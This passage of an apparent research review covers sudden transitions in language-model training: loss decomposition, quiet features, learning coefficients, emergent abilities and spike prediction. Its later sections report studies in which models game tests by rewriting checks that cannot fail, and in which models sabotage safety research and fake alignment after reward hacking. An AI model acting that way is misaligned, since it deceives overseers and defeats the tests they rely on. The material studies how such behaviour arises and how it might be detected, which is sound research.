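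A sudden drop appears in the average only if many tokens improve together. If 100 of the groups dropped within the same 100 steps, the average would fall by 0.2, ten times the usual rate. Induction heads may produce a visible bump because copying helps with many kinds of text at once.

Real loss curves flatten out instead of falling in a straight line. Barez and colleagues describe Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, a theory in which networks learn discrete abilities, some needed more often in the data than others. If networks learn the rarer ones later, each new ability affects fewer tokens and lowers the average loss by less.

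### Dividing the loss with POLCA

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) introduces Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), a method for finding such drops without knowing in advance which skills to look for. Following the loss on each token separately is not enough, because one token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. POLCA also divides each token's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

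1. The researchers choose a small set of directions in the space of all weights. At regular intervals in training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply and which is at right angles to those already chosen. They discard directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run, because these probably reflect oscillation.
2. For each token and direction, they estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement in that direction.
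3. They add up these changes over training, which gives one curve per token and direction, called the projected loss.
4. For each direction, a clustering algorithm groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The second step uses the slope of the loss. For a token $x$, a direction $b$ of length one and weights $\theta_t$ at checkpoint $t$, the contribution is approximately

$$\bigl(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\bigr)\,\bigl(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\bigr),$$

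plus a correction for curvature. If the slope along $b$ is −4 and the weights move 0.05 in that direction, the contribution is −0.2. Movement in another direction might add 0.15 to the same token's loss, and the total would then fall by only 0.05. POLCA can reveal a large change that the total conceals, but a large change along one direction doesn't necessarily mean that the model's predictions improved by that much.

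### Carrying digits and placing commas

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on three-digit addition, where they knew which skills each token required. In 348 + 275 = 623, the model has to carry a one into both the tens and the hundreds. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters and followed 5,000 output tokens along up to 50 directions.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but only POLCA separated tokens that needed a carry from those that did not, as the table shows. A breakthrough counts as late if it is dated after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off.

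| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

The first row is an unfair baseline for the share of carries, because clustering the ordinary loss produced only two clusters, while POLCA could take the best result from dozens of directions. Random directions had the same advantage and reached 90%, so most of the success at finding carries doesn't depend on choosing special directions. Finding the late breakthroughs does depend on that choice, though the count of them may be somewhat too high. The formula used to date them picks the sharpest upward bend in a curve, which in a falling curve comes where the drop ends, so some of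 these drops may have begun before step 1,000.

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained commas after a parenthetical phrase, and another contained "from" and "the" after the first clause of a sentence. The projected losses of several clusters changed suddenly while their ordinary losses stayed smooth. Clustering the ordinary losses revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

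Kangaslahti and colleagues had no ground-truth labels for these clusters, so they used software to tag each token and the three before it by part of speech. A cluster qualified for a label if one or two tags covered at least 70% of its tokens at a given position. The researchers then refined the label by reading the ten most typical examples. The tokens in a labeled cluster therefore probably have something in common, but this does not show that a particular circuit formed when the projected loss dropped. The researchers did not remove any components to test for one.

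### Features that form before the loss falls

A network can also learn something useful without any improvement in its loss, even on the relevant tokens. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search. They did 18,544 training runs with widely varying amounts of computation. No run repeated its training examples, so the networks could not memorize the answers first and generalize later, as networks do in grokking.

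For six of the tasks, the best loss achievable with a given amount of computation hardly improved over a large range of computation and then fell steeply. Individual training runs had the same pattern.

To see what the networks learned during the slow phase, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the intermediate results of standard algorithms. Examples are the carry bit when adding numbers and the queue of points still to visit in a breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from the start. Well before the loss began to fall, the probes predicted several of these results better than probes on untrained networks did. The researchers call these quiet features.

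Binary addition shows why the loss can stay flat in the meantime. Each bit of the answer is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the carry are 1. Suppose the network has worked out the carry and one input bit but cannot yet use the other. With random inputs, the answer bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss stays at 0.69, the same as for guessing. The loss can fall to zero once the network can use the remaining bit. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the delay may occur because the tasks are all-or-nothing in this way.

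They tested whether the features mattered by removing them. If a probe calculates $w\cdot x+b$ from the network's internal vector $x$, replacing the vector with

$$x^*=x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

makes the probe's output zero, which means it considers both values of the feature equally likely. This is the smallest change to the vector that has that effect. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy on binary addition, in percentage points, compared with removing a random direction. "Next input bit" is the bit of the first number that the network needs for the next digit.

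| Bits in each number | Carry removed | Next input bit removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32 | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64 | −75.1 | −6.4 |

Removing the queue lowered accuracy on breadth-first search by 43.6 points, and removing the carry lowered accuracy on multiplication by 20.3 points. The results for the next input bit were much less consistent. The network may store this bit in more than one place, in which case removing one direction would not erase it.

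These ablations show that the trained networks need the features, but they don't show that forming a feature early caused the later drop in loss. For many quiet features, probe accuracy rose with training computation and then fell in the networks trained with the most, which may have switched to a different representation.

It is uncertain how common quiet features are in language models, whose tasks are rarely so strict. Barez and colleagues cite one similar case, in which a model's attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in its factual knowledge, shortly before that knowledge improved rapidly.

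### The local learning coefficient

Probes can find only the features that researchers think to look for. Singular learning theory, the Bayesian theory behind the formula $nL+\lambda\log n$ given earlier, offers a more general measure, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. It measures how degenerate the loss surface is around a network's current weights. A surface is degenerate where the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss.

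The definition of $\lambda$ uses the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the range of acceptable weights has width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. With a loss of $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda=\tfrac14$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the first range ten times narrower but the second only about three times narrower. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes zero to $\lambda$.

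The coefficient therefore acts as a count of the weights in effective use, with each ordinary weight contributing one half. It differs from sharpness. A loss of $100w^2$ curves much more sharply than $w^2$, but both have $\lambda=\tfrac12$ because the range of acceptable weights shrinks at the same rate as the allowed loss falls.

Researchers cannot calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a transformer, so they estimate it. Starting from a checkpoint, they take many small random steps, guided by the gradient and a pull back towards the checkpoint. They then measure how much higher the average loss is over these steps than at the checkpoint. A small increase indicates a degenerate surface and a low coefficient.

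### Stages of training in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small networks. They marked a stage boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling, then looked for changes in the network that matched each stage. The first network was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters.

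| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the current one alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses positions in the text and learns common short sequences |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model learns from context |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The stage boundaries are not clearly visible in this model's loss curve. In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun to read from and write to the same part of the model's internal vectors, before any measurable induction-related change in attention patterns or output. The coefficient fell during the third stage, which suggests that the network became simpler while part of the circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain this drop.

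The second network, which had about 50,000 parameters, learned by step 40,000 to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in its input. Over the next 280,000 steps, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. The test loss, which covers mostly typical inputs, would not have shown the decline on large ones.

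Four of the language model's five stages and all five of the regression model's stages appeared in all five random seeds. Hessian-based curvature measures revealed only one of the regression model's four stage boundaries. The coefficient thus detected changes that the loss and these curvature measures did not.

One reason for caution is that the coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimates were stable anyway, but no theory explains why. The number of stages also depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau. They chose the matching measurements after finding the stages, so a match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

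### Looking at single attention heads

A single local learning coefficient for a whole network can hide changes in its parts, just as the average loss can. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time in the same kind of two-layer language model, holding all other weights fixed.

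The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated. When a clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the types the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour, such as induction heads and heads that memorize common sequences. In the second layer, heads that memorized more sequences tended to have higher coefficients.

Wang and colleagues also measured the coefficient on code. Two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. When they switched that head off, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that the head had partly specialized in code.

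The method also revealed a reorganization that nobody had described before. Some first-layer heads initially memorized simple sequences. They later began to pass information to heads in the second layer, though they were still involved in predicting sequences. One second-layer head matched closing brackets to opening ones. Late in training, disrupting only the information it received from these first-layer heads made it worse at closing nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones.

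### Are most transitions too small or too gradual to find?

Critics of this approach accept that the stages are real but argue that dependencies between components explain them more simply than a special theory of phases. A model cannot learn three-word sequences until it can use word order, and it cannot complete an induction circuit without a previous-token head. On their account, each component becomes useful only when others are in place, so the loss on each skill falls in an S-shaped curve.

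Another objection is that a network might learn the behaviours that matter most for safety gradually across a large share of its weights, or through a huge number of tiny transitions that blur together. Even the best-known transition is not very sudden in the small language model, where stages 3 and 4 lasted a combined 10,500 of the 50,000 training steps.

Supporters reply that transitions probably come in many sizes and that researchers naturally found the largest ones first, so better tools should reveal smaller ones. They accept that the approach could fail if every change that matters for safety is too small to study with the computing power available.

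POLCA and the learning coefficient for single heads support part of this reply, since both revealed changes that the average loss did not. But each method measures changes in either one direction of weight space or one component, so both could miss a behaviour that develops evenly throughout the network. The models tested were also tiny by current standards. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. The learning coefficient may be easier to scale up, because Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

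### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

Conversely, a benchmark can suggest a sudden change that did not happen. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

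If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, the chance that it gets all $L$ tokens of an answer right is roughly $p^L$. The table uses $L = 5$.

| Probability of each correct token | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the improvement in $p$, while the share of perfect answers stays low and then climbs steeply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to lack the ability altogether.

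Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models of different sizes. The jump in accuracy became a smooth improvement when they counted the token edits needed to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also reviewed BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and found that more than 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. That percentage could partly reflect how often the benchmark uses those measures. But the jumps disappeared when they rescored Google's LaMDA models with a measure that gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

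Later studies found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested training checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the error in the probabilities. However, the study compares performance with loss, and a model may take a long time to move from one loss level to the next, so the improvement may be gradual over the course of training.

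*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seeds. On an addition task, the models fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance, even on a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If larger models are more likely to end up in the good cluster, average performance across seeds could rise smoothly with model size even though few individual runs end between the clusters.

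*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics changed abruptly at the same point in training, with no visible change in the loss curve. The paper attributes these changes to internal reorganization. But some of the statistics, such as word length and vocabulary, describe the text the model generates, so they are only indirect evidence about its circuits.

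*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that scoring or mixtures of tasks partly explain many reported jumps, while others are real transitions. Replacing an all-or-nothing score with a smooth one is not enough to tell them apart. Continuous scores are usually averages over many questions, and an average can hide sudden progress on each one. A continuous measure can also jump when the underlying change is gradual. In experiments by Naidu and colleagues, cross-entropy, a continuous measure, dropped abruptly, but some of the features the networks needed had been forming well before the drop.

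## Do harmful changes in behaviour or goals arrive suddenly during training?

Harmful behaviour has risen suddenly in some training runs and gradually in others. None of the best-documented cases is known to have coincided with a loss spike. Most of the evidence comes from two later stages of training. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

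### Why a change in behaviour may not be a change of goal

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the subject of the training data and does not come from a loss of ability. They also fine-tune a second model on the same prompts with harmless answers. If only the model trained on bad answers changes, those answers caused the change.

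Even a broad change in behaviour leaves the model's goal uncertain. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, but the two goals produce the same behaviour until someone moves the coin.

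A model that gives harmful advice on many subjects may have acquired a new goal, may be imitating a type of malicious character from its original training text, or may have lost part of its earlier safety training. Researchers still disagree about which explanation is right.

Researchers can also look for an internal direction, a pattern in the model's vectors that they can strengthen or remove. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found such directions for misaligned characters. If strengthening a direction makes harmful answers more common, the direction influences them. But Barez and colleagues warn that such an intervention can affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. A model that pursues the same outcome by different means in new situations, even when it isn't rewarded for doing so, would be better evidence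 of a goal.

### A sharp turn in one learned direction

The best-known claim of a sudden internal transition comes from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which Turner, Soligo and colleagues published in June 2025. They fine-tuned models on harmful material, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and made the trainable part as small as possible. This part is called a rank-1 adapter. The original weights $W$ stay fixed, and the adapter adds one term to the output of a layer:

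$$Wx+s\,(a\cdot x)\,b.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $s$ is a fixed scale. Training changes only the vectors $a$ and $b$, where $a$ determines which inputs activate the adapter and $b$ is the direction the adapter adds.

Because the adapter is so small, its path through training is easy to follow. For either vector, call its value at step $t$ $v_t$. Turner and colleagues compared the path over the five steps before $t$ with the path over the five steps after it:

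$$\frac{(v_{t-5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert}.$$

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it reverses. The paper reports a sharp turn over a narrow range of steps, along with a spike in the gradient's overall size, and links the turn to the start of misaligned answers.

The model's answers may not change when the vector $b$ changes direction, because they also depend on its length. Suppose $b$ turns towards harmful answers at step 200 but is only a third of the length needed to change the model's answers. If it then grows slowly, harmful answers will appear much later, and perhaps gradually. Researchers can check for this by multiplying the adapter's output by three at every checkpoint. Harmful answers would then appear at step 200, when the direction formed, although the model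 would not yet give them at normal strength.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using risky financial advice. They too found a sudden turn, at around step 200, and the model did become misaligned. But they saw no accompanying gradient spike that they considered clear and genuine, and the turn did not match the rise in misaligned answers. When they trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the sudden turn did not recur.

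This refutation is weaker than it seems because they compared the turn in a single rank-1 adapter with answers from a different run, which had larger adapters throughout the network. The two runs may have changed at different times.

Rao and colleagues also found that an abrupt change in behaviour can depend on a superficial property of the data. At first, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched the lengths of the answers, the second round made the model misaligned again.

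### Late and gradual changes during fine-tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. A model counted as misaligned if the insecure-code copy's completions were significantly worse than the secure-code copy's. Only two of the 12 models met this standard with both random seeds.

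For each run in which misalignment appeared, the table shows the last checkpoint during the 40 training steps at which the two copies did not differ significantly, and how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
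| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they became measurably misaligned. A developer watching only the task score would have seen little change in it when the misalignment appeared.

The table shows when the change became detectable but not how sudden it was, because even a slow rise becomes statistically significant at some step. The change was most clearly sudden in DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed, where the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. With Qwen3-235B, the last safe step was twice as late in one seed as in the other.

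Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. For most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment grew logarithmically as the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss brought a roughly similar increase. The researchers also varied the learning-rate schedule, in one case raising and lowering the rate repeatedly, but no schedule made models much less misaligned at the same training loss. Because these results compare misalignment with loss instead of training steps, a sudden fall in loss could still bring a sudden rise in misalignment.

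As with benchmark results, a scoring threshold can make a gradual change look abrupt. Many studies count an answer as misaligned if a judging model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Such a threshold is unlikely to explain the DeepSeek result, because Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores.

A steady overall rate of harmful behaviour could hide a sudden jump in one kind of harm. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, and found that models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. They compared models only before and after fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether any behaviour changed suddenly.

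Misalignment may not depend on one fixed set of internal features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized changes in selected features associated with misalignment. This worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned when training continued. Either the penalty became too weak or the network learned another way to produce the same behaviour.

### How reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In coding exercises, for example, a model may make the tests pass even though its program is wrong.

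Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the tests. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed. Both models went through the same three phases in all five seeds:

1. In the first 10 steps or so, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new versions.
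2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and rarely succeeded.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that could not fail, and successful hacking came to dominate.

The turning point depended on how often the model was rewarded for solving problems honestly. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could influence each update, hacking became dominant sooner. With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model never reached the third phase. So reward hacking can become dominant quickly when the balance between two strategies shifts, even if both were available from the start.

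Wu and Tang found a direction inside the models associated with taking shortcuts. They measured it separately in the original model and after training, and the two versions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The models' activity aligned more strongly with this direction during training. The models seem to have used an existing concept more often instead of forming a new one.

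In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the weight updates shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs (*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). The updates can shift in this way while the direction that represents a concept stays the same.

It is hard to predict from the initial model alone when hacking will start. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. A model that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

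Reward hacking that appears during reinforcement learning may also have been learned earlier. *Countdown-Code* reports that models learned to hack from a preceding round of fine-tuning in which only 1% of the examples contained reward hacks. The behaviour resurfaced when reinforcement learning began.

### Gradual preparation before visible hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked what a 14-billion-parameter model could recognize before it hacked regularly. They rewarded the model for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, and used a complete set to check whether its programs worked.

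At each checkpoint, they gave the model finished programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how someone could exploit the difference. They also looked for each ability in the model's internal activity before it answered. The table gives the approximate training step at which each ability passed the threshold for its measure.

| Ability | In internal activity | In answers |
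|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the difference | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least a quarter of answers at two consecutive checkpoints, began around step 164. By then, the abilities it required had been developing for more than 100 steps. The hacking rate later approached 65%.

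The reward would not have revealed the problem. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, which looks like successful training, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

### From reward hacking to broader misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking could lead to much broader misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models on coding environments from the company's own training. Models that learned to exploit the tests also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

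Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, and tracked hacking and misalignment during training. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to hack, its hacking rate reached nearly 100% within 24 steps, and scores for broader misalignment rose alongside it. Misalignment did not rise in the other runs.

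These curves are averages over several runs, so they could hide a sudden jump in each one.

When the prompt described hacking as acceptable in that setting, Jose and Stastny's models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never hacked. So a high reward or hacking rate would not have shown which models had become broadly misaligned.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), an earlier replication at the UK AI Security Institute, found only some of the broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* likewise describes models that learned to reward hack without becoming severely misaligned.

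In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the combined measure of the three abilities began to rise about 45 steps before misalignment on questions unrelated to coding did. The measure explained 77% of the variation in misalignment between checkpoints. Both quantities rose during training, so this is only weak evidence of a causal link.

### Did the models acquire new goals?

Some of the models' behaviour looks like pursuing a goal. Beigi and colleagues copied their model at about step 180 and closed two of the three loopholes. Within 60 steps, 85–91% of its hacks used the remaining one. But training still rewarded that loophole, so the model may simply have learned another habit.

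Another branch shows that a model can largely stop a behaviour without losing the ability to do it. When the team began to reward the model for passing the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% of answers to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the measure of the underlying abilities hardly changed. After 80 steps, the team brought back the original reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. These results are evidence that the model could still recognize and exploit the loopholes, but not that it still wanted to cheat.

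A model's statements about its attitudes are no more reliable. Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then expressed this view consistently, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, they ended up more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Learning to hack should have done little further harm if the view had governed how they generalized.

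### Collapses with a numerical or optimizer cause

A reinforcement-learning run can also fail because training breaks down. Barez and colleagues describe a classification that separates this kind of collapse from reward hacking by outcome. In reward hacking, the measured reward is high while the quality that human users would perceive falls, whereas in a collapse both fall. By this standard, Beigi and colleagues' run was reward hacking, since its reward kept rising.

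The outcome of a collapse does not show what caused it, but one possible cause is rounding. Large systems often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the updates, and rounding differences can lead the two programs to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If one program's probability is 0.1% higher for every token in a 1,000-token answer, its probability for the whole answer is about 2.7 times as high. Training methods that weight updates by this ratio can then make a badly distorted step.

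Adam's delayed second moment could also contribute. Many of these experiments score each answer relative to others for the same problem:

$$\text{relative score}=\frac{\text{reward}-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

If all the answers to a problem earn the same reward, every relative score is zero and the problem adds almost nothing to the gradient. A long period of nearly identical rewards could let Adam's second-moment estimate decay, and the next group of answers with differing rewards might cause an oversized step. This follows from the mechanism behind Adam's spikes, but none of these reward-hacking studies tested it.

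Forking a training run from a checkpoint and changing one factor in each copy can separate the possible causes. More precise arithmetic should prevent a collapse caused by rounding but leave reward hacking intact. Closing the loopholes in the environment should stop the reward hacking without preventing the collapse. Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their coding environment, and the models trained on the repaired version did not become more misaligned.

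### Was any harmful shift marked by a loss spike?

Researchers reported no loss spike at the start of a harmful shift in any of these experiments. The closest finding is a gradient spike in Turner and colleagues' work. Rao and colleagues did not clearly reproduce it; they saw gradient spikes near steps 700 and 1,400, but these came when the training data switched between risky and safe advice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment grew as the loss fell.

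This is only moderate evidence that such spikes do not occur, because most of the studies focused on answers, rewards or internal measures and did not search the loss for brief events. In reinforcement learning, the level of the loss is also a poor indicator of how the model earns its reward, because the relative scores for a problem average zero whether its successful answers are honest or hacks. Even a spike that coincided with a harmful change could be a coincidence, since harmless spikes are common in large runs.

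Ordinary training is more likely to produce these harmful shifts than to reproduce their timing or shape. Anthropic's result came from production environments, although the company also trained the models on artificial documents. Other experiments made the change easier to produce or see by using uniformly harmful data, hints about how to cheat, or permission to rewrite the tests. The sharp turn is especially hard to extend to ordinary training, because a rank-1 adapter confines learning to a single direction, while ordinary training can spread the same change over billions of weights.

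Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the only two models that became misaligned with both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters. Wu and Tang observed their three phases in models with at most 4 billion parameters.

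## Could spikes and other training signals warn of important changes?

None of the harmful shifts described in the previous section is known to have coincided with a loss spike, but developers could still watch training signals for early warnings. A signal might predict the next spike, reveal that something inside the network is changing, or help developers judge whether a change matters. A signal that does one of these well may be useless for the others.

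### Predicting a spike

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested warning rules on small transformers that learned addition modulo 97 without weight decay, a setup prone to slingshot spikes. They counted a spike when the loss rose to at least ten times its recent level, and counted a warning as correct when it came within the 500 steps before a spike. They set the warning thresholds using 16 training runs, aiming for at most 2 false alarms per 10,000 steps, and then tested the rules on 16 new runs.

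One simple rule uses the roughness of the loss curve. With $x_t$ as the logarithm of the loss at step $t$, roughness over the last 500 steps is

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{SD}(x_t-x_{t-1})}{\mathrm{SD}(x_t)},$$

where SD is the standard deviation. Pure random noise gives about 1.41, while a smooth, steady fall gives a value near zero. The rule warns when the curve is unusually smooth.

A more elaborate rule estimates the dimension of the pattern in the loss and triggers a warning when that dimension is low. It treats each run of 20 consecutive loss values as a point and counts how many other points lie within a set distance. Doubling that distance doubles the count if the points lie along a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a surface.

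| Signal | Spikes predicted (of 23) | False alarms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Dimension of the loss pattern | 22 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent loss | 23 | 2.34 |
| Lowest recent gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Largest attention logit | 4 | 1.70 |

The test runs had 128,000 steps in total, so the roughness rule produced at most 31 false alarms alongside its 23 correct warnings. Slingshots occur after the training loss has become tiny, and the lowest recent loss was a successful warning signal. This suggests that the rules may detect the stage of training in which slingshots happen rather than the approach of a particular spike. A language model's average loss never gets that low. Attention logits, which grow before a different kind of instability, were almost useless as a warning signal in these tests.

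*K2-Horizon* had much less success with the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. The paper estimated how the chance of a spike in its largest model depended on the gradient norm in earlier steps, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. Each standard deviation of increase in the logarithm of the gradient norm during the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable predictive power.

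Even the signal in the last ten steps is weak in absolute terms. The history kept from the first phase has about one spike per 2,500 steps, so a one-standard-deviation increase in the signal would raise the chance of a spike at the next step to only about 1 in 1,300. The team also suspects that the increase is already part of the spike. Their monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes, far too rarely to act on a ten-step warning.

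The team did not test roughness, so it could still work better than the gradient norm in large runs. Curvature along the gradient is closer to the cause of many Adam spikes, but it takes too much compute to measure continuously in a large model.

### Predicting grokking from early signals

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a warning in the first 400 steps of training. They trained small transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. After removing the slow trend from the training loss, they measured the energy of the remaining oscillations,

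$$E=\sum_{t=1}^{400}\tilde L_t^{\,2},$$

where $\tilde L_t$ is the loss without its trend. The settings with stronger early oscillations resembled those with high test accuracy after 10,000 steps. In one example, the network memorized its training data within 300 steps and generalized at around step 7,000, so such a warning could come thousands of steps ahead.

The evidence is that a map of the settings that produce oscillations resembles a map of the settings that produce grokking, but it includes no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Learning rate and weight decay affect both, so the oscillations might add little to what an engineer already knows from the settings. High learning rates also increased oscillations without causing grokking. A stricter test would keep the settings fixed and check whether oscillations predict which random seeds lead to grokking.

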